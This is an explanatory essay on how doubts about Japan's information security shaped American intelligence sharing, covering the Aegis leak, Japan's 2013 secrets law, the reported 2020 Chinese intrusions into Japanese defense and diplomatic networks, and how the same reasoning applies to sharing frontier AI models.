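# Japan's network security weaknesses and American caution about sharing secrets and advanced AI

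## How an ally's security affects what it is told

Japan and the United States have been allies under a security treaty since 1960, and the alliance depends partly on shared secrets, such as intelligence about China and North Korea and technical data on American weapons. Officials speaking anonymously said that the United States told Japan in 2020 that Chinese hackers were inside Japanese government networks. American officials later warned that weak security could slow the sharing of military data. Japan has not confirmed that any defense secrets leaked. A related question arose in 2026, when Japan sought and received access to American AI models whose developers restrict who may use them.

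The central issue in both episodes is information security, which means keeping secrets from people not entitled to them. A state's information-security maturity is how completely and reliably it does this, and a state can be strong in some parts of the job and weak in others. An American official deciding what to tell Japan has to judge that maturity from outside, usually with poor information, and also judge what the United States gains by telling.

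### Why states share, and what a leak costs

No intelligence service covers everything. *Improving U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Allies and Partners* (Byman, 2025) draws on more than 35 interviews with American and allied officials and experts. Much of what they valued in partners was access. Estonia's service has many Russian speakers, and some allies keep an official presence in Iran or North Korea, where Americans have little or none. South Korea gives the United States human intelligence (from people) and receives signals intelligence (from intercepted communications) in return. Sharing also benefits the giver when the ally sends nothing back, because governments that work from the same facts plan together more easily. One former allied official told Byman that American assessments had shaped their country's view of the world in dozens of small ways.

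Sharing a secret with an ally also creates a risk that it will leak. In *Defection and Hierarchy in International Intelligence Sharing*, the political scientist James Igoe Walsh distinguishes two ways this can happen. The recipient may deliberately pass the secret to a third state to serve its own interests, or it may lose the secret unintentionally because someone with access works for another government. A hacker inside the recipient's network can cause the same unintentional loss without recruiting anyone.

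A leak can reveal both the secret itself and the sources and methods behind it, meaning the people and techniques used to obtain it. If an adversary learns that the United States has located a missile unit, it moves the unit. If only four officers knew where the unit was, the adversary also has a short list of suspects. If the report came from an intercepted message, the adversary changes its codes, and the United States loses every later report from that intercept. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson 2019) argues that fear of exposing sources and methods stops states from revealing intelligence even when they want to, for instance to show that another country has broken international rules. The paper's proposed remedy is to share the intelligence with a recipient that can keep secrets. In the nuclear case, states shared more with the International Atomic Energy Agency once it became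 better at protecting what they gave it.

### A simple rule for sharing

Walsh has governments set the benefits of sharing against the likelihood and the cost of a partner's defection. Boiled down to one line, the sender should share when

benefit > probability of a leak × cost of a leak.

Suppose, for illustration, that giving an ally a certain report benefits the United States by 10 units and that a leak would do 200 units of harm. If the chance of a leak is 3%, the expected loss is 6, so sharing is worthwhile. If weaker security raises the chance to 10%, the expected loss is 20 and sharing is not worthwhile, even though the report is the same and the ally is just as friendly. The break-even point is a 5% chance of a leak.

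Official American doctrine looks similar but is stricter on paper. DSCU's *Technology Transfer, Disclosure, Export Controls, and International Programs Security*, a training text from the Pentagon's school for people who manage arms sales and military aid, gives the formula "Best Interest of U.S. to Provide Access + Adequate Protection = Potential Access". Both conditions are required. However large the benefit, the recipient must give classified military information substantially the same protection as the United States does. The rule is somewhat flexible in practice because an interagency committee can grant exceptions.

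The probability also depends on who is trying to steal the secret. Byman points out that Al Qaeda had little chance of penetrating an allied intelligence service, whereas China and Russia are trying hard to do so. An ally's security may therefore be too weak for sharing intelligence about China, even if it was good enough for sharing intelligence about terrorism.

### The five parts of information-security maturity

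An ally's security maturity can be split into five parts. Its networks must keep intruders out. People who handle secrets must be vetted, normally through a background check that leads to official permission, called a security clearance. Contractors, who build the weapons and often hold the drawings, must meet similar standards in their own offices. The law must let the government vet people and punish those who leak. Finally, the ally must be able to detect intruders or thieves who get past the other protections.

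One weak part of an ally's security can be enough to stop the United States from sharing a secret. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a secret can leak through networks, staff or contractors, and that each route has a 1% chance of a leak. If the routes fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is about 3%, and in the example above the United States shares. If the contractors' figure is 8% instead, the total is just under 10%, and the United States does not share. Even perfect security for the networks and staff would only lower the total to 8%, which is still too high.

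Law and detection are not routes themselves, but they affect all three. A government with no legal power to check an engineer's background has to take the employer's word. Detection mostly affects how much is lost, since an intruder caught within a day takes a few files, while one who stays for two years can read whatever passes through the system. It also affects how much anyone can learn from an ally's record, because a country that reports no breaches may have had none or may have missed them.

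The same logic applies to groups of countries. Byman cites the scholar Jennifer Sims, who holds that the least trusted member generally sets the quality of what a group exchanges. That is one reason the United States has mostly dealt with Japan and South Korea separately. The big exception is the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, whose members have had more than 70 years to build shared procedures.

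### Originator control and security agreements

States' basic safeguard for the secrets they share is originator control, the rule that whoever supplied a secret decides who else may see it. If the United States gives Japan a report, Japan may not pass it to South Korea without American consent. The rule also applies within the American government. According to the Defense Security Cooperation University (DSCU), an American official who has met every condition for releasing military information still needs approval from the agency that produced it. Some American intelligence reports are marked ORCON to show that the originator controls further sharing. ODNI, the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies, lets recipients share these reports with bodies the originator has approved in advance.

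Two governments usually bind themselves to protect each other's military secrets through a General Security of Military Information Agreement (GSOMIA). The United States has a GSOMIA, or a broader agreement that covers other classified information, with about 72 countries, according to the Defense Security Cooperation University (DSCU). Japan signed its GSOMIA in 2007. A typical agreement bars transfer to third parties, requires secrets to be sent only through government channels, sets rules for contractors, allows each side's security experts to visit the other, and requires an investigation when secrets go missing.

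A GSOMIA does not oblige anyone to share. Japan's agreement with Canada has been in force since January 2026, and its first article rules out any reading that compels an exchange (*Agreement Between the Government of Canada and the Government of Japan*, Canada Treaty Series, 2026). The agreement also lets the provider attach extra written limits to particular information. Such an agreement should somewhat lower the probability of a leak in the sharing rule, but it consists of promises, and the promise to investigate a loss is worth little if the recipient never notices the loss.

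The United States also sends teams to foreign governments and their defense industries to assess both their ability and their intent to protect American secrets, according to DSCU. The teams review personnel, information, industrial and physical security. Their findings can change a classified list that sets the highest level of information each country may receive in each category. This is probably the most direct link between an ally's security and the information it receives.

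Walsh points to a further option, which is to change the partner's system. A stronger state can train the weaker one's officials, pay for new equipment, help reorganize its agencies, or supervise them directly. In the early Cold War, the United States worried a good deal about leaks from West Germany, but it shared secrets with it anyway and took a direct role in managing West German intelligence. Under such an arrangement, the weaker state gives up some independence and the stronger one has to pay for the oversight.

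### Sending less instead of nothing

Besides sharing a report in full or withholding it, a sender can share only part of it. American agencies routinely do this with tearlines, which ODNI's 2012 directive *Tearline Production and Dissemination* defines as portions of a report that give its substance without identifying sensitive sources, methods or operations. An agency normally has seven days to answer a routine request for a tearline, and 24 hours when a threat to Americans is imminent.

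Removing the sources makes the report less useful, because the ally can no longer judge how good the evidence is, but it reduces the harm from a leak much more. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the redacted report is worth 4 instead of 10, and that leaking it would do 20 units of harm instead of 200. The table gives the benefit minus the expected harm.

| Chance of a leak | Full report | Redacted report | Better choice |
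|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | +4 | +3.4 | Full |
| 4% | +2 | +3.2 | Redacted |
| 10% | −10 | +2 | Redacted |
| 25% | −40 | −1 | Neither |

At 10%, the full report is not worth sending, but the redacted one still is. At 4%, the full report passes the simple test, but the redacted one does better. A careful sender therefore starts redacting at a risk well below the level at which it would refuse outright.

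The US handles arms sales similarly. GAO's *Technology Release and Foreign Disclosure* (2026), a study by the US Congress's audit office, reports that when reviewers refuse a foreign request for sensitive technology, Pentagon officials often change the request or the equipment so that it can be approved, for example by substituting a different communications device. According to a review on H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum for historians and political scientists, Melinda Haas and Keren Yarhi-Milo use "compartmentalization" for the wider practice of telling an aligned state limited but truthful things about one's military plans.

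This makes the effect of weak security hard to observe. An ally with poor networks may keep receiving regular but less detailed reports, and may not know what the originals contained. Counting refusals to share intelligence would therefore miss most of the effect.

### What the rule leaves out

Nobody knows the true probability of a leak, and the officials who estimate it have their own interests. Byman found that the American system harshly punishes individual officers who release something by mistake. A leak could end an officer's career, so officers have a strong reason to mark documents as closed to all foreigners. Some of the caution an ally encounters may come from this and have little to do with the ally.

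The rule also treats each report as a separate decision, but governments often trade intelligence for other things. Walsh notes that Britain kept sharing with the United States after the Second World War partly because it hoped for help with atomic weapons. If governments can win concessions by sharing intelligence, they can also do so by withholding it, and a true complaint about a partner's security can serve as a bargaining position. Reviewing Walsh's later book, *International Politics of Intelligence Sharing* (2010), in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, one reviewer accepted that money and training can secure cooperation but thought the degree of shared interests mattered most between nations.

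Politics also affects what an ally is told. According to GAO, Washington gave Ukraine priority after Russia's invasion in February 2022, and some technology reviews that would normally have taken a year took weeks. In March 2025 the United States briefly suspended intelligence support to Ukraine. The Atlantic Council's *By alienating its intelligence partners, the US risks losing more than trust* describes the suspension as a shock to NATO allies. In these accounts, neither decision depended on how well Ukraine kept secrets.

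The rule's largest omission is the harm done by withholding, since it scores a refusal as zero. Byman argues that allies left uninformed may be slow to recognize a danger, and that governments working from different assessments cooperate badly in a crisis. In the example, if keeping the full report back would damage the alliance by 12, then sharing it at a 10% risk would do less harm, for a net loss of 10. Byman accepts roughly this conclusion and recommends that the United States relax some security requirements for allies, help them improve their security, and expect some violations along the way. He wants more high-level sharing with Japan, among other countries. How convincing this is depends on how large one thinks the damage from withholding is, which Byman concedes is hard to measure.

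### Four things an ally might receive in AI

The same weighing applies to frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, but "sharing AI" can mean at least four things.

- Hosted access is use of a model that stays on its developer's or a cloud provider's computers. A thief could get the login, and with it the use of the model, as well as whatever the ally's staff had typed in.
- Early access for testing lets a government's experts try a model before its release. A leak could reveal what the model can do and which tricks get around its safeguards.
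- Vulnerability findings are reports of flaws that a model has found in software. A leaked report would show attackers where to break in until someone repairs the flaws.
- Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever copies them can run the model without its developer, so a leak would give away the model itself.

For advanced AI, the closest equivalent to a redacted report is hosted access. It gives the ally much of the benefit, and the provider can cut it off if something goes wrong. A provider cannot recall stolen weights, so specialists grade the defenses around them by how strong an attacker they could stop. An ally whose security is too weak for it to hold the weights might therefore still easily qualify for hosted access.

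An ally with weak networks is more likely to leak vulnerability findings, but it also needs them most urgently. The findings are most useful, and most dangerous if leaked, before the flaws are fixed. Withholding them leaves the ally's systems open to anyone else who finds the same flaws.

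## Before 2020: leaks, hacks and secrecy laws

### "Spy heaven"

American doubts about Japan's ability to keep secrets long predate the hacking reports of 2020. During the Cold War, Soviet operatives cultivated Japanese journalists, politicians and intelligence officers by exploiting their weakness for food, drink, money and gambling. Richard Samuels, a political scientist at MIT, told the Washington Post for a 2023 investigation, reprinted in Stars and Stripes, that the Soviets bragged among themselves that Japan was "spy heaven". American officials were unhappy with how much leaked. "They did what you would expect, which was to share less," Samuels said. They also told Japan why, and suggested they would share more if it protected secrets better.

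Leaks were probably not the only reason the United States shared less with Japan. After 1945 the American occupation dismantled Japan's military, and for decades the country had almost no intelligence service. Japan was very good at foreign economic analysis but weak on diplomatic and military matters, according to MIT's *A look at Japan's evolving intelligence efforts*. If access is much of what American officials value in a partner, as Byman found, Japan would likely have received less than other partners even with perfect security.

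In October 2000 the Institute for National Strategic Studies, part of the Pentagon's National Defense University, published *The United States and Japan: Advancing Toward a Mature Partnership*, by a bipartisan group of 16 American specialists including Richard Armitage and Joseph Nye. The "Armitage-Nye report" said that intelligence sharing with Japan "contrasts sharply" with the increasingly close ties the United States had with its NATO partners, and it urged Japanese leaders to win support for a new law to protect classified information.

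The group attributed the closeness with NATO to world events, shrinking budgets and new missions such as peacekeeping, and did not blame leaks for the gap. It also gave Tokyo three tasks and Washington four, including jointly staffing analysis centers and supporting Japan's wish for its own satellites.

Some intelligence sharing continued throughout this period. *A one-sided Affair* (Soesanto 2020) quotes a 2008 NSA memo whose author complained that the Japanese defense ministry's signals intelligence directorate was "still caught in a Cold War way of doing business", referring to its reluctance to work in multinational groups or with other Japanese agencies. The memo's author still considered the directorate a good one-on-one partner, and from 2012 it was learning from the NSA how to run its own cyber operations.

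### The Aegis leak

Aegis is an American system of radar and missiles that defends warships against air attack. In early 2007, police in Kanagawa, near Tokyo, searched the home of a Japanese petty officer while investigating his Chinese wife's immigration status. They found data on the Aegis radar and its transmission frequencies, according to The Japan Times' *Noncom with Chinese wife took Aegis secrets home* (2007). The petty officer served on a destroyer without Aegis and was not authorized to have the data.

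Investigators traced the leaked data back through several people. Police alleged that in August 2002, Lieutenant Commander Sumitaka Matsuuchi copied the data onto a compact disc at the Yokosuka naval base and mailed it to an instructor at a naval school in Etajima (Stars and Stripes, *Japanese officer arrested in alleged leak of Aegis data*). The instructor made copies, which dozens of students and teachers passed around, according to the Taipei Times (2007). The petty officer said he got his copy from a more junior sailor, who had no authorization either (The Japan Times Weekly, *MSDF data on defense leaked*, 2007). Police arrested Matsuuchi in December 2007.

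The leak that police described passed entirely through Japanese sailors and did not require any of them to be a spy. Defense Minister Shigeru Ishiba mostly blamed a poor sense of security and admitted that the ministry had been slow to control portable storage. The data had been out of official control for more than four years, and the leak was discovered only because of an immigration case. In August 2006, police had found that another sailor had taken home data on foreign submarines. He had been traveling to Shanghai to visit a woman from a karaoke bar.

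Police arrested Matsuuchi under a 1954 law that protects military secrets received from the United States. The maximum sentence under that law was already ten years, so light penalties do not explain the leak.

The leak's consequences for Japan are harder to establish. StrategyPage's *Intelligence* (2007) reported that in July 2007 the United States stopped shipping parts for an Aegis upgrade on the destroyer Kongo, but this is thin evidence for such a serious step. World Politics Review's *F-22 Export Ban, Collective Security Test U.S.-Japan Defense Ties* reported that Washington was said to be wary of selling Japan the F-22 stealth fighter because of the leak. The United States already banned F-22 exports, so the leak can at most have helped to keep the ban in place.

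Leaked American diplomatic cables are better evidence of the official response. WikiLeaks' *cable 07TOKYO3690* (2007) reports that the two governments opened talks in a new Bilateral Information Security Task Force on August 1, 2007, and agreed two days later on a three-phase plan to strengthen Japanese practice. The Japanese side had at first hesitated over measures that would bind the whole government. In WikiLeaks' *cable 07TOKYO3618* (2007), Defense Minister Yuriko Koike promises a full investigation of the leak and, in the same conversation, urges the Americans to move quickly on missile defense. American officials therefore seem to have chosen Walsh's option of changing the partner's system rather than cutting the partner off.

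### The 2007 agreement

Before the two governments signed their GSOMIA on August 10, 2007, they arranged the sharing of sensitive technical data case by case. The preamble refers to a commitment that ministers from both countries made in October 2005, so the agreement may not have been simply a reaction to the Aegis leak, despite the timing.

The text, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs publishes in both languages, requires each side to clear the officials who handle the other's secrets and to keep a register of those officials at every facility. Japan must inspect any contractor before giving it American secrets, and periodically afterwards. It must also tell the United States immediately if any of those secrets are lost or may have been lost.

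However, the agreement left Japan much of the control over how it protected shared secrets. Its protections apply only as far as they are consistent with the recipient's own laws. Computer systems that carry shared secrets need security accreditation, but each government accredits the systems it uses. American security officials can visit, but only after consultation and at places both sides have agreed on.

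Washington had also wanted stiffer penalties for leaks but did not get them in 2007. The newspaper Sankei reported that the agreement began under existing Japanese laws, with maximum sentences ranging from one year to ten, according to a US embassy press summary in Scoop's *Cablegate* (2007). Leaking secrets from the United States carried up to ten years, and leaking Japan's own "defense secrets" up to five. The Japanese government had been cautious about a tougher secrecy law because the public strongly opposed one.

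### The 2013 secrets law

Shinzo Abe, who became prime minister for the second time in December 2012, pushed the state secrets law through. The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed it on December 6, 2013, amid what *Tense Diet Passes New State Secrets Law* calls its biggest imbroglio in recent years. Abe also set up a National Security Council, modeled partly on the American one. American pressure was only part of the reason for these changes. In *Special Duty*, Samuels (2019) examines three forces behind changes in Japanese intelligence: the strategic environment, technology and past failures. He attributes the recent revival mainly to the strategic environment, meaning North Korea's missile tests and China's rise.

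The *Act on the Protection of Specially Designated Secrets* (English version on the government's Japanese Law Translation site) lets ministers and agency heads designate information as secret if it concerns defense, diplomacy, counterterrorism, or the prevention of espionage and similar activities. The information must not already be public, and its disclosure must risk severe damage to national security. A designation lasts up to five years and is renewable. Extending it beyond 30 years requires cabinet approval, and the limit is 60 years except for subjects such as weapons, codes and human sources. In December 2025 the government was preparing to add information critical to economic security, according to Adnkronos' *Japan to Add Economic Security to Scope of Designated Secrets* (2025).

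An official or contractor who leaks a designated secret faces up to ten years in prison, or up to two if the leak was negligent. Stealing such a secret for a foreign country's benefit, including by hacking, also carries up to ten years. Inciting an official to leak one carries up to five years.

The law requires a background check, which covers officials, police and contractors' employees. The person must consent, and the check is valid for five years. Investigators look at links to espionage or terrorism, criminal and disciplinary records, past mishandling of information, drug use, mental disorders, drinking and finances. They also record the nationality of the person's close relatives and of anyone living with them. The checks on drinking and debt address weaknesses that Soviet officers had exploited. Ministers, vice-ministers and the prime minister's special advisers are exempt, although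 the Soviets had also cultivated politicians.

The act also excludes the kind of secret that leaked in the Aegis case, because technical secrets about American-supplied equipment stay under the 1954 law. The new act changed the protection of other material, such as intelligence reports and defense plans, including information from foreign governments. That material was probably what American intelligence officials cared about most, but the change would not have prevented the Aegis leak, in which a disc was mailed from Yokosuka.

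Critics thought the law gave officials too much power over the press. *Japan's 2013 State Secrecy Act* (2014) argues that the law gives examples of the four areas without really defining them, so officials decide what they include, and that it does not protect people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. It cites Nishiyama, a reporter who obtained evidence that the government was lying about the terms on which the United States returned Okinawa. Prosecutors charged him with instigating a leak, and he received a suspended four-month sentence. UN human rights experts also criticized the bill, the national bar association declared "strong opposition", and 265 people had signed a protest by scholars before the vote.

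A clause in the act treats newsgathering as lawful if its sole aim is the public interest and the reporter neither breaks the law nor uses "extremely unjustifiable means". Judges have a lot of room to interpret that phrase, and the 2014 article rates the Supreme Court's record on individual rights as very poor. The objection is serious for a democracy, but it concerns how much the government may hide, and it gives an American official no reason to think Japan would protect secrets poorly.

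### Intruders in the networks

While politicians argued over penalties, hackers were getting into Japanese networks from abroad. Soesanto's chronology, compiled at ETH Zurich, includes these cases.

| When | Target | What the intruders took |
|---|---|---|
| March 2011 to November 2012 | JAXA, the space agency | Possibly specifications of launch vehicles |
| July 2011 | Lower house of the Diet | Usernames and passwords, with access to emails |
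| August 2011 | Mitsubishi Heavy Industries | Disputed |
| 2011 | Diplomatic offices in nine countries | Unknown |
| 2012 | Agriculture ministry | Over 3,000 documents, including 20 top-secret ones on trade talks |
| April 2013 | JAXA | Technical data on a space station module and a supply craft |
| July 2014 to October 2016 | Keidanren, a business federation | Emails and documents |
| May 2015 | Japan Pension Service | Personal data on 1.25 million people |
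| September 2016 | Self-Defense Forces' network | Unknown |

Mitsubishi Heavy Industries mattered most to the United States because it built F-15 fighters and Patriot missile batteries in Japan and worked for the American companies Raytheon and Lockheed. The intruders infected 83 computers at no fewer than 11 sites, including a shipyard that built destroyers and a plant that designed missile guidance systems. The company said that no classified information had leaked. A month later, the newspaper Asahi reported that the attackers had likely obtained military data on warplanes. Both accounts could be true, since much useful military data is not classified. The Japanese government learned of the breach from the press, and officials were furious that the company had not told them.

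The 2016 case appears the most alarming but is also the least certain. Kyodo News reported that intruders, possibly working for a state, entered computers at the National Defense Academy and the National Defense Medical College and through them reached the Ground Self-Defense Force's system. The defense ministry temporarily banned internal internet use. Soesanto found no public information on how far the intruders got or whether they took anything.

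China is the obvious suspect in many of these cases, but the strength of the evidence varies. Security companies tied some of the campaigns to Chinese groups, while Soesanto listed other cases only because the targets matched Chinese interests. Breaches alone also did not set Japan apart from the United States. Around the time of the pension breach, the US government announced that hackers had taken personal information on 22.1 million people from its own personnel office.

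### WikiLeaks and Japanese distrust

Japan had its own reasons to be suspicious of the United States. In 2015 WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents, disclosed that the NSA had been spying on 35 Japanese targets, including cabinet members and Mitsubishi. Joe Biden, then vice president, called Abe to apologize, according to the Washington Post investigation in Stars and Stripes.

The disclosure made it harder for the United States to help Japan find intruders. To clean up another country's network, American specialists need access to it or at least detailed results from it, and the NSA has much of the expertise. After 2015, any Japanese official who received an NSA warning about a hacked network could reasonably wonder how the agency knew.

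### What Japan had fixed by 2019

By 2019 Japan had a security agreement with the United States, a ten-year maximum sentence for leaking its most sensitive secrets, and background checks for most people who handled them. These measures largely met the request the Armitage-Nye group had made in 2000. They worked best against the old problem of indiscreet or corruptible insiders.

Network defense had improved more slowly. Japan's first national information security strategy, in 2006, did not mention state-backed hackers. The military set up a joint Cyber Defense Group in 2013, but in 2019 it was still growing from 150 people to 220. In peacetime, the Self-Defense Forces had no legal authority to act against attackers outside the defense ministry's own systems. Security companies kept reporting new Chinese hacking campaigns against Japanese agencies and manufacturers in 2017 and 2018.

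The 2013 law applied to contractors only if they held designated secrets, and only for those secrets. It left out much of the sensitive information in private hands, and the Diet did not create a clearance system for economic security information until 2024 (Suzuki 2024, *Establishment of a Security Clearance System in the Economic Security Sector*).

Detection was still poor. Intruders had stayed in one JAXA computer for 20 months, and Keidanren's network had been compromised for 27 months before the company that ran its computers noticed suspicious traffic. The pension service did better, going public within weeks, but the police closed their investigation into that breach in May 2018 without result.

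## 2020 and 2021: the reported Chinese intrusions

In 2020, by most accounts, American intelligence spotted intruders whom Japan's own monitoring had missed. In August 2023 the Washington Post, in an investigation reprinted by Stars and Stripes, reported that Chinese military hackers had got into Japan's classified defense networks. It credited the discovery to the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps secure American government networks. In February 2024 Japan's Yomiuri newspaper reported that China had been reading Japanese diplomatic cables. Both papers relied on unnamed officials, and neither government has published technical evidence.

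### The embassy cables

In the summer of 2020, the United States warned Japan that China was extensively monitoring cables between the Foreign Ministry in Tokyo and the embassy in Beijing, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Breached by Japan's Diplomatic Network in China*, a South Korean summary of the Yomiuri story. The Americans did not give details of what had leaked or explain how they had found out.

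Diplomatic cables are formal written messages in which an embassy reports what its contacts have said and the foreign ministry sends instructions. Anyone reading cables to and from the Beijing embassy could have learned Japan's position before a negotiation with China, and perhaps which Chinese officials were speaking too freely to Japanese diplomats. Cables also contain classified information that foreign governments have given to Japan, so those governments had reason to worry too. The United States alerted Japan to this intrusion, although the 2007 security agreement obliges Japan to tell the United States at once if it may have lost American military secrets.

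Accounts differ on who noticed the breach. A Kyodo News story in The Japan Times (2024) cited one government source who said that Japan had detected the attack while Shinzo Abe was prime minister, that is, before mid-September 2020. Ryall, in *Japan risks losing trust of US, other allies*, reports that Tokyo apparently knew nothing until Washington told it. Both versions could be true if Japanese technicians found traces of the intruders after an American tip. The difference matters because it is safer to share secrets with an ally that can detect intruders itself than with one that relies on Washington to do so.

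### The defense networks

The NSA discovered the breach of Japan's defense networks in the fall of 2020. Three former senior American officials told the Post that hackers from the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, had "deep, persistent access". The hackers "appeared to be after anything they could get their hands on", including plans, capabilities and assessments of military shortcomings. The assessments may have been the most useful to China, since they would show where Japanese officers thought their own military was weak. A former American military official who was briefed on the breach called it "shockingly bad".

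Other outlets repeated the Post's story with less careful wording. The Post's phrase "appeared to be after" describes what the hackers were looking for, but Katsumura (2023), in *Japan Cannot Confirm Security Leak After Report Says China Hacked Defense Networks*, described hackers "accessing information" on the same subjects. Six months later, The Asia Business Daily wrote that the breach had exposed a large amount of information. Katsumura also says the access began in 2020, whereas the Post dates only the discovery. The hackers could have been inside long before the NSA noticed them.

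### One campaign or two

The two accounts overlap enough that it is easy to run them together.

| | Diplomatic cables | Defense networks |
|---|---|---|
| First press report | Yomiuri, February 2024 | Washington Post, August 2023 |
| American warning or discovery | Warning in summer 2020 | Discovery in fall 2020 |
| Alleged intruder | China, with no agency named | The PLA |
| Sources | Several unnamed government officials | A dozen unnamed American and Japanese officials, current and former |
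| What the intruders reportedly got | Cables between Tokyo and Beijing, contents unknown | Deep access, with no public list of files |
| American visitors afterwards | Gen. Paul Nakasone | Nakasone and Matthew Pottinger |

Nakasone, who headed both the NSA and US Cyber Command, the American military's hacking and network-defense force, appears in both stories, but the dates are hard to reconcile. Ryall says he briefed Japanese officials about the cables in summer 2020. *Yomiuri* (2024), from the Azerbaijani news agency Report, says the summer warning went through diplomatic channels and Nakasone visited afterwards. According to the Post, he traveled after the fall discovery, and by the time he got home Donald Trump was contesting the November election. He may have made two trips, or the newspapers may be describing a single trip that dealt with both problems.

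Japan's response to the cable warning also suggests some connection. Japan inspected and strengthened systems at the Cabinet Intelligence and Research Office, the Public Security Intelligence Agency, the national police and the foreign and defense ministries, and kept the United States informed of progress. The two governments therefore seem to have treated the weakness as common to the whole security establishment. Different groups of hackers may still have been responsible, because China has several organizations that spy on foreign governments, and more than one could have been interested in Japan.

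Investigators normally call intrusions a single campaign when shared malware, shared control servers or similar habits suggest that the same operators ran them. Nobody has published such evidence for Japan in 2020. Outsiders know only that officials described breaches of two different systems within a few months of each other and blamed China for both.

### How intruders reach closed networks and encrypted lines

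Both systems should have been hard to get into. Governments usually keep their most sensitive military data on closed networks, which have no connection to the public internet, so a hacker abroad cannot email an infected attachment to a computer on one. But people still need to move files in and out, on memory sticks or through a guarded gateway to another network. An intruder can get in by either route, or through a technician's infected laptop or new equipment that arrives with malicious code already installed.

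Getting information out is harder. Malicious software on a truly isolated computer can collect files for years, but it needs a memory stick, an insider or a connection to get them out. If the phrase "deep, persistent access" is accurate, it suggests some link to the outside existed, perhaps one the network's managers did not know about. The reported 2016 intrusion, which went through two defense colleges, may have been a precedent.

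The Foreign Ministry's cables traveled over an encrypted IP-VPN, according to the Kyodo source quoted in Asian Lite's *'China Hacked Japan's Diplomatic Channels'* (2024). A virtual private network (VPN) makes shared lines behave like a private one. An ordinary VPN sends scrambled data across the public internet, while an IP-VPN uses a telecommunications company's own network, where the company's equipment keeps each customer's traffic separate. With encryption added, someone who taps the line or works for the company gets only scrambled text. Fuji's *Japan Must Further Enhance its Intelligence Defense and Gathering Capabilities* quotes, in English, the newspaper Sankei, which also described a special encryption method and a line isolated from the regular internet.

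Encryption protects a diplomatic cable only while it is traveling. A diplomat in Beijing types the message in plain text, a device scrambles it, and another device in Tokyo turns it back into plain text. An intruder who controls a computer at either end can read the message without breaking any code. Stealing the encryption keys or tampering with the device would also work. An embassy is also hard to defend because the host government controls the streets and most of the phone lines around it and can pressure local staff.

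VPN equipment can itself be the weak point. Japan's Ministry of Justice describes attacks in which intruders enter an organization's internal network by exploiting flaws in the devices between that network and the internet. Japan's space agency lost information through such a flaw, in a case that became public in 2024. The ministry's review of attacks in 2021 points to two other routes into Japanese companies. One is software flaws that nobody yet knew about, and the other is overseas offices with weaker security. In network terms, embassies are overseas offices too.

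All of this is general. The route that the intruders used in 2020 is not public for either the cables or the defense networks.

### Nakasone and Pottinger in Tokyo

Nakasone and Pottinger, the White House deputy national security adviser, went to Tokyo and briefed the defense minister, who was worried enough to arrange for them to alert the prime minister in person. The Post does not name the prime minister, but based on its timeline he was probably Yoshihide Suga, who had succeeded Abe in September. The Japanese were taken aback and indicated they would look into it. One former senior defense official said the two Americans flew home "thinking they had really made a point".

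During the presidential transition, American officials told Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's incoming national security adviser, about the breach. But they were also dealing with SolarWinds, a Russian operation that had planted malicious code in widely used software and stolen information from several US agencies. Some American officials had the impression that the Japanese hoped the issue would go away. By early 2021 the new administration had settled in, and the Chinese hackers were still in Japan's networks.

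More emergencies followed that spring. Chinese hackers broke into Microsoft Exchange email servers at at least 30,000 organizations in the United States, and a criminal cyberattack shut down one of the country's largest fuel pipelines for six days. Anne Neuberger, a senior NSA official whom Biden had put in charge of cybersecurity at the White House, knew about the Japanese breach when she arrived but spent much of her first year on these other problems.

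Unnamed officials in the South China Morning Post's *US warned Japan that China was hacking its defence networks, officials say* blamed Tokyo for the delay. They described several American delegations, a year of warnings, and too little sign of Japanese action. Tokyo probably does bear some of the blame, because only Japan could clean its own networks. But the Post's chronology shows that American attention lapsed too, so the year's delay is weaker evidence of Japanese carelessness than it looks. American agencies had also just failed to notice Russian hackers in their own systems.

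### The American team Japan turned down

In 2021 Cyber Command offered Japan a hunt-forward team, which searches a partner's networks for intruders at the partner's invitation. Such teams had already worked in Ukraine, North Macedonia and Lithuania. The team would have measured the extent of the breach in Japan and begun removing the Chinese software.

Japan declined. "They were uncomfortable having another country's military on their networks," a former American military official told the Post. The discomfort was reasonable, because people hunting for hidden software need wide access to a network and learn how it is built, where the important files are and which defenses do not work. An ally could later use that knowledge to spy. Japan also remembered the WikiLeaks disclosure of 2015. One person familiar with the talks admitted that the Americans were asking for "an unprecedented level of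 access" and that any sovereign country would have been cautious.

The two governments compromised. Japanese commercial firms would inspect the networks for weaknesses, and a joint team from the NSA and Cyber Command would review the results and advise on fixes. White House staff and Japan's National Security Council set up regular technical exchanges and video calls, as did defense officials in both capitals.

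This kept Americans out of Japanese systems, but it probably made the work slower and less accurate. The reviewers saw only what the firms had thought to collect. They may have known from secret intelligence where to look, but they could hardly tell company employees without putting that intelligence at risk. A hunt-forward team could have acted on its own intelligence and followed a trail from one computer to the next without waiting for another report.

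In public, relations were cordial. In August 2021 Yasuhide Nakayama, then state minister of defense, visited Cyber Command and spoke of "a new chapter" in the two countries' cyberspace work, according to the South China Morning Post. That fall, however, Washington came across new information that underlined the severity of the Chinese breach and showed that Japan had made little progress in closing it.

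### What Neuberger could not say

Neuberger flew to Tokyo with a few other officials in mid-November 2021, despite Japan's pandemic lockdown, and met senior military, intelligence and diplomatic officials. She told them what the United States knew and made clear that the White House wanted the problem fixed. She could not tell them how American agencies knew, because she had to protect sources and methods.

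The Japanese had already asked for proof, according to a former intelligence official cited in the South China Morning Post. An intelligence agency might discover a breach like this by watching the hackers' servers, having an informant among them, intercepting the stolen files on their way to China, or being inside the victim's network itself. Schneier (2023), in *China Hacked Japan's Military Networks*, notes that the public does not know how the NSA discovered this one.

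Explaining how the NSA knew would have been unusually dangerous in this case. If the NSA had been watching the hackers' own servers and Neuberger had said so, Japanese officials would have written it down, quite possibly on the networks the hackers were reading. China could then have moved its operation to new servers and shut the Americans out. In terms of the sharing rule, the breach itself raised the probability of a leak to close to 100%.

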